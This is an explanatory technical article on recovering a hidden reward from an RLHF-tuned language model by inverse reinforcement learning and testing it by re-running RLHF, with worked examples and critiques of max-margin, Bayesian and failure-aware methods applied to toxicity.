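# Re-running RLHF with a reward recovered by inverse reinforcement learning: does it reproduce the original model?

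## What does it mean to re-run RLHF with a recovered reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to tune a language model to behave as its makers want. A second program, the reward model, scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Outsiders can usually talk to the finished model but cannot see the reward behind it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that estimate that reward from the model's behaviour. Re-running RLHF tests the estimate by tuning the model again from its state before RLHF, this time on the estimated reward, and checking whether the result behaves like the model under study.

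### RLHF, with toxicity as the example

Suppose a company has a language model that often completes angry prompts with insults, and it wants to tune the model with reinforcement learning to produce fewer of them. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The model before tuning is the starting model.

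The company needs a number for how good each output is. People find it hard to score outputs consistently, but they can say which of two is better, and each such judgement yields a preference pair. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine outputs per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The team then split each ranking into pairs.

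The usual bridge from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of output $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A polite reply that scores two points above an insult should win about 88% of the time, and two replies with equal scores should split the votes evenly. Training the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities fit the labellers' recorded choices. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by convention.

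The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make outputs that scored better than expected more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Most of the work discussed here uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the language model.

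Left alone, this loop tends to go wrong. A reward that measures only toxicity gives full marks to an empty reply, or to the same bland sentence every time. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big).$$

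Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from $\pi$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $\pi$ makes each output than $\pi_0$ does. An output whose probability has doubled incurs a penalty of about $0.69\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to $\pi_0$, and a small one lets it move further away to increase the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the outputs and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since the labellers judged style and the penalty kept the text coherent. The tuned model therefore depends on $\pi_0$ and $\beta$ as much as on the reward, which matters when someone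 tries to infer the reward from the model.

Most studies of re-RLHF use no human labellers. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) and *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) use a toxicity classifier instead, and define the reward as the negative of the toxicity score. The rest of the loop works as above.

### The reverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while IRL infers the reward from behaviour assumed to be good by some standard. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Auditing a language model is close to the second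 use, except that the system is a model somebody else has trained. The behaviour is text, and IRL looks for a reward that would account for the difference between the tuned model's text and the starting model's.

Many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy and later writers mostly call non-identifiability. In the simplest case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. More realistically, if a detoxified model neither insults nor swears, a reward against insults and a reward against swearing both fit its outputs. More samples might separate those two. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of data can separate two rewards that induce exactly the same behaviour.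 They add that the ambiguity does no harm if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. In re-RLHF that use is retraining, so the recovered reward need not equal the original as long as training on it produces the same model.

### Why fitting the text is not enough

Retraining a model takes much more compute than scoring a file of text, but it is useful because a reward can sort toxic from polite text very well and still poorly explain what drove the tuning.

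A reward that only penalises swear words will score the tuned model's reply higher in nearly every pair if the starting model mostly swears when it is being toxic. But training on this reward gives the model an incentive to drop the swear words and none to drop the insults. The sampled text contained few examples that could expose this flaw, such as insults in clean language. Optimisation can produce many more, because it moves the model towards outputs that neither of the two sampled models was likely to write.

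This is a known problem outside language models. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned in simulated control tasks and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents sometimes behaved badly even though the agent trained alongside the reward had behaved well. McKinney and colleagues call this a relearning failure, and argue that a method has learned a policy rather than a reward if it produces good agents only when they are trained alongside the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward can also rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a model extremely slowly, if it gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the model is likely to produce.

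An auditor who wants to know whether tuning rewarded flattery, or length itself, will look for signs of it in the recovered reward. If that reward cannot produce a model like the audited one, those signs may have little to do with the incentives that shaped the audited model.

### The test as a sequence

With a reward of the researchers' own choosing, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a training reward, and tune the starting model on it with PPO and a KL penalty. The result is the original model, which papers often call the expert policy.
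2. Give the original model and the starting model the same prompts, and pair up their outputs.
3. Fit a reward that scores the original model's output above the starting model's. This is the recovered reward.
4. Take a fresh copy of the starting model and run RLHF again with the recovered reward in place of the training reward, keeping every other setting the same. The result is the retrained model.
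5. Compare.

The pairs in step 2 look like the preference pairs of ordinary RLHF, but nobody has judged them, and the labels record only which model wrote which text. On some prompts the original model will write the ruder reply, and that reply will still be labeled as the better one. Bou and colleagues therefore treat the original model as a noisy source of preferences and rely on the Bradley-Terry formula to account for the occasional reversed label.

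Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) call step 4 "re-RLHF" in *Learning from Failures*. Joselowitz and colleagues call it "IRL-RLHF", and Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) call it "forward verification" in *IR³*.

To test a method for uncovering hidden rewards, the researchers start with a reward they chose themselves, so that they can check the recovered reward against it. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar when they first tested RLHF on text, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of human labellers. Because they knew the reward exactly, they could calculate the best policy available at a given KL divergence and see how far their trained models fell short of it.

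Much of this is unavailable for a commercial model whose reward is secret. The auditor has no training reward to compare the estimate with, and has to guess $\beta$ and the PPO settings in step 4. The auditor must also use judgement to choose the prompts. Joselowitz and colleagues advise picking any set that captures the property of interest, which assumes that the auditor already has a property in mind. The tuning can also involve more than one reward and one penalty. For example, the main InstructGPT models also mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

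Access is another obstacle. Beigi and colleagues need only samples from the two models to recover a reward, but retraining requires fine-tuning the starting model, which an outsider may be unable to do if the model is closed. An auditor could substitute an open model, but a difference in the outcome might then come from the substitute and not from the reward.

### Three comparisons

A claim that some method "recovers the reward" can rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

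The test that needs the least compute compares the recovered reward with the training reward, without any retraining. Researchers score the same texts with both and measure the agreement, for example by rank correlation or by STARC, a family of distances that ignore differences that cannot affect the best policy. High agreement is encouraging, but Beigi and colleagues warn that two rewards can agree on average and still differ in exactly the cases where the difference affects training. Low correlation is also inconclusive, because different rewards can explain the same behavior (non-identifiability). Researchers often also report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the recovered reward scores the original model's output higher. This measure does not use the training reward, and shows only that the recovered reward fits the kind of data it came from.

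To compare the retrained model with the original, one can compare their behaviour. One can measure how often each produces toxic text on held-out prompts, the KL divergence between their output distributions, or how often a judge prefers one model's answers to the other's, where 50% means no overall preference. Some of these tests are more demanding than others. Two models can have the same toxicity rate even if one avoids toxic text by changing the subject and the other by softening its wording.

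RLHF is noisy because each run samples its own outputs and learns from them, so even a perfectly recovered reward would not produce an exact copy of the original model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. A reference rerun, which is a fresh RLHF run on the training reward with a new seed, shows how close a match to expect. If the reference rerun differs from the original model in toxicity by two percentage points, then a model retrained on the recovered reward that also differs by two points is about as close as the correct reward would get it. Bou and colleagues base their test on a similar comparison, judging the retraining by whether its reward, KL divergence and toxicity follow the course of a run on the training reward. An auditor cannot make this comparison if the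 training reward is secret.

### The share of the gap closed

Raw scores are awkward to compare across studies. Suppose the original model is toxic on 8% of prompts and the retrained model on 11%. If the starting model was toxic on 20%, retraining has reproduced most of the improvement. If the starting model was at 12%, it has reproduced very little. The share of the gap closed puts the starting model into the calculation:

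$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{start}} - m_{\text{retrained}}}{m_{\text{start}} - m_{\text{original}}},$$

where $m$ is a model's score on one chosen measure. The first case gives $9/12$, or 75%, and the second gives $1/4$, or 25%. Beigi and colleagues report a figure of this type with the training reward as the measure, and Joselowitz and colleagues give toxicity scores for all three models, from which the share follows.

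A share of 100% means the retrained model matches the original on that measure, and a negative share means retraining moved the model the wrong way. A share of 130% is also a failure to reproduce the original, because the retrained model has overshot it, even though the new model may be less toxic, which a developer would welcome.

The share becomes unreliable when the original tuning achieved little. If RLHF lowered toxicity only from 20% to 19%, a half-point swing between runs moves the share by 50 percentage points. Computing the share for several reference reruns as well helps show how much of that is chance. The choice of measure matters just as much. On toxicity alone, a retrained model that answered every prompt with an empty string would have a share above 100%.

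## How is a reward recovered from a preference-tuned model?

The toxicity studies that retrain a model use three extraction methods: max-margin IRL, Bayesian IRL and failure-aware IRL. Each method trains a small scoring function to distinguish the original model's text from the starting model's, and uses the score as the reward.

### The shared recipe

All three methods start from the paired outputs, with $y^+$ from the original model and $y^-$ from the starting model. An encoder, which is a pretrained network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts each output into features $\phi(y)$. The encoder stays frozen, so training changes only a small scoring head on top of it. In the simplest case the head has one weight per feature,

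$$\hat r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y),$$

and a pair enters the calculation only through the difference $d = \phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)$. The head orders the pair correctly when $\theta \cdot d$ is positive.

Suppose the two features are counts of swear words and insults. The starting model's reply has two swear words and one insult, and the original model's reply has no swear words and one insult, so $d = (-2, 0)$. Weights of $(-1,-1)$ put the original model's reply two points ahead, but so do weights of $(-1,+5)$, which would reward insults heavily. We can't infer the weight on insults from this pair because both replies have the same number of them.

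Real features are harder to interpret than this. Bou and colleagues average the language model's own internal vectors over the text, while Patel and colleagues use MiniLM, a small off-the-shelf sentence encoder. Both methods produce a list of numbers, and no single number stands for swearing. If the encoder gives a sarcastic insult and a compliment the same features, no choice of weights can give them different rewards.

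Since the labels record only which model wrote each reply, the head learns to detect authorship. If tuning also shortened the replies, or left the original model with a favourite opening phrase, those habits help the head tell the models apart as much as politeness does. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough head, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these labels would converge on the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which is theoretically related to the training reward.

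The way researchers sample the outputs also matters. Joselowitz and colleagues generate at temperature zero, so each model always picks its most probable next word. This gives consistent outputs, but RLHF shifts the probability of every possible reply, and comparing only these outputs misses most of that shift. Bou and colleagues capture more of it by randomly sampling continuations of about 20 tokens each.

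### Max-margin IRL

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted machines to learn tasks such as driving from an expert, because it is hard to specify how a driver should trade off competing goals. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Two policies with the same average feature values then earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's averages does as well as the expert.

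Joselowitz and colleagues print a version of this algorithm for language models. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Compute the average features $\mu_E$ of the original model's outputs, and start a list of rival policies with a random one.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, that put the original model furthest ahead of its closest rival. In symbols, maximise $\min_{\pi} w\cdot(\mu_E - \mu(\pi))$ over $w$.
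3. Generate text guided by this reward, for example by fine-tuning a policy on it.
4. If the new policy scores within a small tolerance of the original model, stop. Otherwise add it to the list of rivals and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is close to a re-RLHF run, so retraining is part of the extraction in the classical algorithm. If the retrained model differs from the original, the next reward has to distinguish the two. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a web essay, describes the loop as alternating between a classifier and a policy search. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, and the search then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

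Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm ends after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. They add that the algorithm may never recover that reward. Their guarantee also allows the policy to behave differently from the expert in ways the reward doesn't measure.

The difficulty is the amount of computation required. According to *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), many standard IRL methods have to find an optimal policy along the way, which for a language model could mean a reinforcement learning run in every round. Joselowitz and colleagues avoid these runs by comparing the original model only with the starting model, and never generating text from the reward they are fitting. Their method therefore also loses the classical guarantee, which depends on the rounds of correction.

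What they implement is simpler. They add a linear layer to the language model's internal representation of a text, and compute the score difference $x = \hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)$ for each pair. Training then minimises

$$L(x) = \max(-x,\; -2x).$$

The loss is twice as steep for wrongly ordered pairs. A three-point gap contributes $-3$ if the pair is in the right order and $6$ if it is in the wrong order. The training details differ from this formula and include a penalty factor and a margin of 5 or 10.

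The implemented method is roughly the first round of the classical algorithm, except that the doubled penalty gives more influence to the pairs that the current weights get wrong. If the two penalties were equal, each training step would move the weights along the average of $d$, which is the difference between the two models' average features. Step 2 of the classical algorithm picks the same direction when the starting model is the only competing model.

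The classical algorithm also limits the length of $w$, whereas the printed loss has no lower bound. Once the total is negative, doubling every weight makes it twice as negative. The size of the scores therefore depends on the margin, if there is one, and on when training stops. Joselowitz and colleagues list scores for a polite note about a Wikipedia deletion and for an abusive comment. The two texts are 8.8 points apart under the training reward, 16.5 under the reward recovered from a model with 70 million parameters, and 44.8 under the one recovered from a model with 410 million. In RLHF, multiplying the reward by five has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by five. Reusing the original $\beta$ with a recovered reward of arbitrary scale therefore changes the relative strength of the KL penalty, which makes the retraining a different experiment.

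The same list shows how much the recovered scores depend on wording. Paraphrasing the polite note barely changes its training reward (5.28 against 5.21), but lowers the two recovered rewards from 14.3 to 6.6 and from 18.3 to 7.8.

Repeated runs with identical settings also gave different results. The recovered rewards' accuracy at telling toxic from non-toxic text ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the smaller model, and from about 30% to 70% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues attribute this to non-identifiability. That would explain the spread if all the runs fitted the pairs equally well, but poor training in some runs could also produce it. The team reports finding its best rewards, with accuracies of 80.4% and 78.2%, only after many attempts. To select a reward by its toxicity accuracy, an auditor would need toxicity labels and would have to know already that the hidden reward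 concerned toxicity.

Labels may have entered even earlier. The main text describes pairs of model outputs, but the training details describe batches of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic examples from a pool of 1,500 labelled sentences from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. To the extent that the scoring head was trained on such sentences, it learned from human judgements of toxicity rather than from the original model's behaviour.

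### Bayesian IRL

If many rewards fit the pairs, a single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is, so Bou and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over the weights.

They begin with a prior, the distribution before any data. Each weight follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$, so no feature starts out as more important than another. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of the observed pairs for any particular weights:

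$$p(\mathcal D \mid \theta) = \prod_i \sigma(\alpha\, \theta \cdot d_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number that sets how sharply a difference in reward turns into a preference. Multiplying prior and likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution after the data.

This posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it. Their approximation $q$ gives each weight its own normal distribution, with its own mean and variance, and treats the weights as independent. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximise

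$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term favours weights that explain the pairs, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Training runs in five rounds, each on a separate fifth of the pairs. Each round lasts 3,000 steps, and its posterior becomes the prior for the next. The reward used for retraining sets each weight to its posterior mean after the final round.

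Bou and colleagues track ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which for independent weights is the sum of the logarithms of their variances. A lower value means a narrower posterior. On Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, it was $-196$ after one round and $-897$ after five, while pairwise accuracy hardly changed, at 0.760 and 0.752. They conclude that sequential updating "effectively eliminate[s] non-identifiability" and that accuracy does not reflect this.

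### What a narrower posterior can reflect

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior however the data are divided, because the likelihoods of the five rounds multiply together to the likelihood of the whole:

$$p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal D_1\mid\theta)\cdots p(\mathcal D_5\mid\theta) = p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal D\mid\theta).$$

Splitting the pairs into rounds therefore cannot remove any ambiguity by itself, so the gap between $-196$ and $-897$ must have another cause. If the single round used only the first fifth of the pairs, the five-round posterior is narrower because it uses five times as much data. If the single round used all the pairs, the more likely cause is the optimiser, which ran for 15,000 steps in the sequential version and presumably 3,000 in the single round. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but a single fit to all the pairs with 15,000 steps would.

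More data does legitimately narrow a posterior, but narrowing is weak evidence that the reward is right. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives the variance $s_{k,j}^2$ of weight $j$ after round $k$:

$$\frac{1}{s_{k,j}^2} = \frac{1}{s_{k-1,j}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_{i \in \mathcal D_k} \mathbb E_q\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\, d_{ij}^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the pair's label is correct. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the variance can only fall, whatever the data are. Swapping the two outputs in a pair changes the sign of $d_{ij}$ and leaves its square alone. If someone shuffled all the labels at random, the predictions would settle near one half, where $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest, and the posterior would tighten at least as fast. Bou and colleagues propose to read a steady fall as evidence of better identification and a rise as a sign of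 conflicting data. For a fully converged fit, the fall is automatic, and a rise would only show that training had stopped too early.

Treating the weights as independent also understates the ambiguity between rewards, which usually shows up as a correlation between weights. Suppose that swear words and insults always disappear together, so that every pair has $d = (-1,-1)$. The data then constrain only the sum of the two weights, not how it divides between them. Let both weights start with variance 1, let the sum in the formula come to 99, and treat the likelihood as roughly Gaussian. The true variance of each weight is then about 0.50, since either one could be large if the other is small. The independent approximation gives $1/(1+99) = 0.01$, so the posterior looks narrow in the direction where the auditor still cannot tell a penalty on insults from a penalty on swearing.

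The log-determinant also adds up over all the weights, so its size depends on how many there are. Llama-3.2-1B's internal vectors have 2,048 entries. If the features keep that width, the gap of 701 is 0.34 per weight, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation about 16% smaller. On the same task, Bou and colleagues report $-1285$ for Llama-3.1-8B and count it as a gain in identifiability. But that model's vectors have 4,096 entries, so its log-determinant is only $-0.31$ per weight, compared with $-0.44$ for the smaller model. The larger model's posterior is therefore looser per weight, assuming both fits started from the same prior.

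The posterior is more useful for flagging unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in prompts, the variance of the recovered reward separated marked outputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity classifier. (AUC is the chance that a random marked output gets a higher value than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula, since the variance of a linear reward is itself a weighted squared distance from the centre of the standardised features. An auditor can use the variance to see where the reward is extrapolating, but not to detect a reward that is wrong on familiar text.

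The better evidence for the later rounds is therefore the rise in AUC for scoring single texts, from 0.795 to 0.832, and any support from retraining on those rewards.

### Failure-aware IRL

Most pairs contribute little to training the head once it orders them correctly by a wide margin. Patel and colleagues focus on what they call "failures", the pairs that the current reward orders wrongly or scores almost equally.

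They add a second head for these pairs,

$$\hat r(y) = \theta_D\cdot\phi(y) + \theta_F\cdot\phi(y) + \text{constant}.$$

The base head $\theta_D$ learns from every pair, and the correction head $\theta_F$ learns only from failures. Using two linear heads does not widen the range of possible rewards, because heads on the same features add up to one linear head with weights $\theta_D + \theta_F$. The split does change how training proceeds. In the experiments, a two-layer network replaces the linear heads.

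Let $\Delta = \hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)$. Patel and colleagues flag failures in two ways. The first uses only the pairs and flags those whose $\Delta$ is below a threshold, which changes over training so that it catches obvious errors first and subtler ones later. In the version they ran, the share of pairs counted as failures fell from 20% to zero over 100 rounds. The second needs a toxicity label for each text and flags a text when its score has the wrong sign for its label.

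All pairs contribute to a base loss. In the max-margin version, this is $\max(0, M-\Delta)$ with $M = 0.8$, so a pair stops contributing once the original model's output is 0.8 points ahead. The max-entropy version uses the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood instead. Failures also contribute to a second, stricter loss, which has a larger margin $M_{\text{fail}}$ or a sharper preference curve. This loss starts with a weight of 10 that decays during training, so it dominates early on. If $M_{\text{fail}}$ were 1.2, a failure with $\Delta = 0.5$ would at first contribute $0.3$ to the base loss and $10 \times 0.7 = 7$ to the failure loss.

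### The theorem about admissible rewards

Patel and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Call a reward admissible if it meets every margin constraint. For standard max-margin IRL the admissible set is

$$\mathcal F = \{\theta : \theta\cdot d_i \ge M \text{ for every pair } i\},$$

and the failure-aware set $\mathcal F_{\text{FA}}$ replaces $M$ with the larger $M_{\text{fail}}$ for the failures. Any weights that meet the stricter constraints also meet the looser ones, so $\mathcal F_{\text{FA}}$ lies inside $\mathcal F$. If the tighter margin rules anything out, it is strictly smaller. Patel and colleagues infer that the method reduces non-identifiability, and that measures such as the distance to the true reward cannot get worse.

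The first step is sound for the max-margin case, but the conclusion about the true reward does not follow. Suppose the original model happened to write the ruder reply to some prompt. The training reward scores that reply lower, say by 0.3 points, while the constraint requires it to score higher by at least $M$. The training reward is then outside both sets, and shrinking the set cannot bring it back in. Even when the training reward starts inside, a larger margin can exclude it, because a true difference of 0.9 satisfies a margin of 0.8 but not one of 1.2. In general, removing candidates from a set cannot bring the nearest one closer to the true reward, and may leave it further away.

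This matters in practice because of how the method picks failures. If the head matched the training reward exactly, the pairs it ordered "wrongly" would be those where the original model had written the worse text. The algorithm would flag those pairs and train the correction head to reverse a correct ordering. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that margin-based flagging can treat ambiguous pairs as errors.

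The shrinkage is also mostly a matter of scale. If $\theta$ meets every constraint at margin $M$, then $\theta$ multiplied by $M_{\text{fail}}/M$ meets all the stricter constraints, and the scaled reward ranks every output as before. Every ranking allowed under standard IRL is therefore still allowed. A penalty on large weights could make some of these rankings harder to reach during training, but the theorem does not cover this.

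For the max-entropy version, Patel and colleagues give a parallel proof about the set of rewards whose loss stays below a given level. The proof works when failures just get more weight. For the sharper preference curve, they assume that sharpening raises the loss on every pair, but it does so only for pairs in the wrong order. For a correctly ordered near-tie with $\Delta = 0.5$, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.31. Some rewards that failed the old threshold can then pass the new one.

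Experiments on Pythia-410M, a small open research model, support the worry about the training reward. Patel and colleagues measured the STARC distance between the recovered and training rewards, where lower is better and 2 is the worst possible score.

| Base loss | Standard IRL | Failures flagged by labels | Failures flagged by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.686 | 0.669 | 0.850 |
| Max-entropy | 0.709 | 0.628 | 0.822 |

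The method moved closer to the training reward with toxicity labels but further away with outputs alone, which is the setting an auditor is more likely to face. The spread between repeated runs also grew, from 0.002 to 0.037 for max-margin, although the theory predicts less variation. Patel and colleagues write in their discussion that the self-supervised variant has the lowest STARC error, but their table contradicts this.

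The margin-flagged max-entropy version was the best of the six at classifying toxic text, with an AUC of 0.922 against 0.885 for its standard counterpart, even though its scores matched those of the original training reward less closely. Both results can hold because classification depends on which side of a threshold a text's score falls, while STARC depends on the relative size of all the scores.

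### What each method needs and assumes

| Method | Labels | Access beyond the two models' outputs | Assumption that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin (Joselowitz and colleagues) | For choosing among runs, and possibly for training | Internal states of a language model | One comparison with the starting model is enough |
| Bayesian (Bou and colleagues) | None for fitting | Internal states of a language model | A linear reward with independent weights describes the ambiguity |
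| Failure-aware, margin flags (Patel and colleagues) | None for fitting | None, since the encoder is a separate public model | Hard pairs are informative and seldom mislabelled |
| Failure-aware, label flags (Patel and colleagues) | A toxicity label for each text | None, for the same reason | The auditor knows which property the tuning targeted |

Access to internal states is not strictly necessary, since an outsider could encode the text with any open model instead. None of the methods uses the probabilities that the two models assign to their outputs, although an auditor who could read those probabilities could recover a reward more directly.

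All of these methods need tuning that visibly changed the model's text. Joselowitz and colleagues tried to recover rewards from models whose RLHF had barely reduced toxicity. The reward recovered from the smaller model gave both polite and abusive comments scores between 422 and 429, and identified none of the toxic text. Patel and colleagues varied the share of pairs in which one output was toxic and the other was not. When such pairs were scarce, every method recovered the training reward poorly, and the failure-aware version was sometimes worse than the standard ones. An auditor can raise that share by choosing provocative prompts, as Patel and colleagues did.

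Bou et al. and Patel et al. also define the reward on the output alone, without the prompt. This is harmless in their toxicity experiments, because the training reward was a classifier that also scored only the output, but it would be a serious restriction for most other goals. Such a reward must give "Yes, definitely" the same score whether the user asked if they should see a doctor about chest pain or if they should ignore it. During retraining, a polite reply would get the same score whether or not it addressed the prompt, so only the KL penalty would keep the new model on topic.

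## When should training on the recovered reward return the original model?

In theory, retraining returns the original model if the recovered reward equals the log of the ratio of the original model's probability for each output to the starting model's, multiplied by the KL coefficient used in retraining. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt makes no difference. Both conditions follow from a formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective, which also implies that some matches are trivial.

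### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over the model's outputs. Now build a new distribution. Multiply each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

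Solving this for $r$ and substituting into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum, and any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_r$. The formula is older than RLHF for language models, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made it widely known and used it to derive DPO, a method that tunes a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

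Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, and $\beta=1$.

| Output | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 2.79, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The tuned model still writes the worst output 18% of the time. Without the KL penalty, it would always write C, and an observer could infer only that C has the highest reward. With the penalty, the probabilities also give information about how much higher C's reward is than A's and B's.

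### Computing the reward from the probabilities

Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to give the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example the log ratios are $-1.03$, $-0.03$ and $0.97$. Each is 1 more than the last, as in the training reward, and the missing constant is $\log 2.79 = 1.03$. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can therefore compute this reward for any text without fitting anything.

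Now take $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ as the recovered reward, where $\pi^*$ is the original model, and retrain the starting model with the same $\beta$. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the optimum is

$$\pi_0\cdot\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_0} = \pi^*.$$

This works for any original model that gives no probability to outputs the starting model cannot produce, even if the original was never trained on a reward. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning on the log ratio, with the reward and the KL penalty weighted equally, is algebraically equivalent to on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities on that text. Re-RLHF on the exact log ratio is therefore an indirect way to copy the original model, and a match shows little more than that the optimiser works.

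The toxicity studies, by contrast, train their scoring heads on sampled text alone. Training on such a reward could easily fail to reproduce the original model, so a match is some evidence that the head has learned the log ratio on the outputs that matter.

### Errors in the reward that retraining tolerates

Suppose the recovered reward is $r(x,y)+f(x)$, where $f$ depends only on the prompt. Each product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ is then multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Their sum over responses, $Z(x)$, is multiplied by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Rafailov and colleagues treat two such rewards as equivalent and note that both give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry formula.

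A recovered reward could thus add ten points to every reply to a cooking prompt and still train the right model. But a rude reply about cooking might then outscore a polite one about football, so the reward would do badly on measures that pool texts from different prompts, such as the AUC for classifying toxic text. A poor AUC therefore doesn't prove that retraining will fail.

### Scale is a different matter

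Doubling every reward in the example to 0, 2 and 4 keeps the ranking the same, but at $\beta=1$ it moves the optimum to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The KL divergence of the retrained model from the original, averaged over the original's outputs, is about 0.24 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The starting model is 0.32 nats from the original by the same measure, so retraining removes only about a quarter of the distance. The average training reward is 0.70 for the starting model, 1.35 for the original and 1.76 for the retrained model, so retraining also overshoots the original, closing 164% of the gap in reward.

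Doubling $\beta$ as well would repair this completely, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. Yang and colleagues work out the general case. If the reward is $\lambda$ times the log ratio and the KL penalty has weight 1, the optimum satisfies

$$\log\pi = \lambda\log\pi^* + (1-\lambda)\log\pi_0 + \text{constant}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the original model. Values between 0 and 1 give a blend of the two models, and larger values go past the original in the same direction. Yang and colleagues deliberately used $\lambda>1$. On mathematics and coding tasks, their students did better than with ordinary distillation, and a student trained on several specialist teachers at once outperformed all of them. Going past the original is useful to a developer, but in a re-RLHF test it counts as a failure to reproduce the original.

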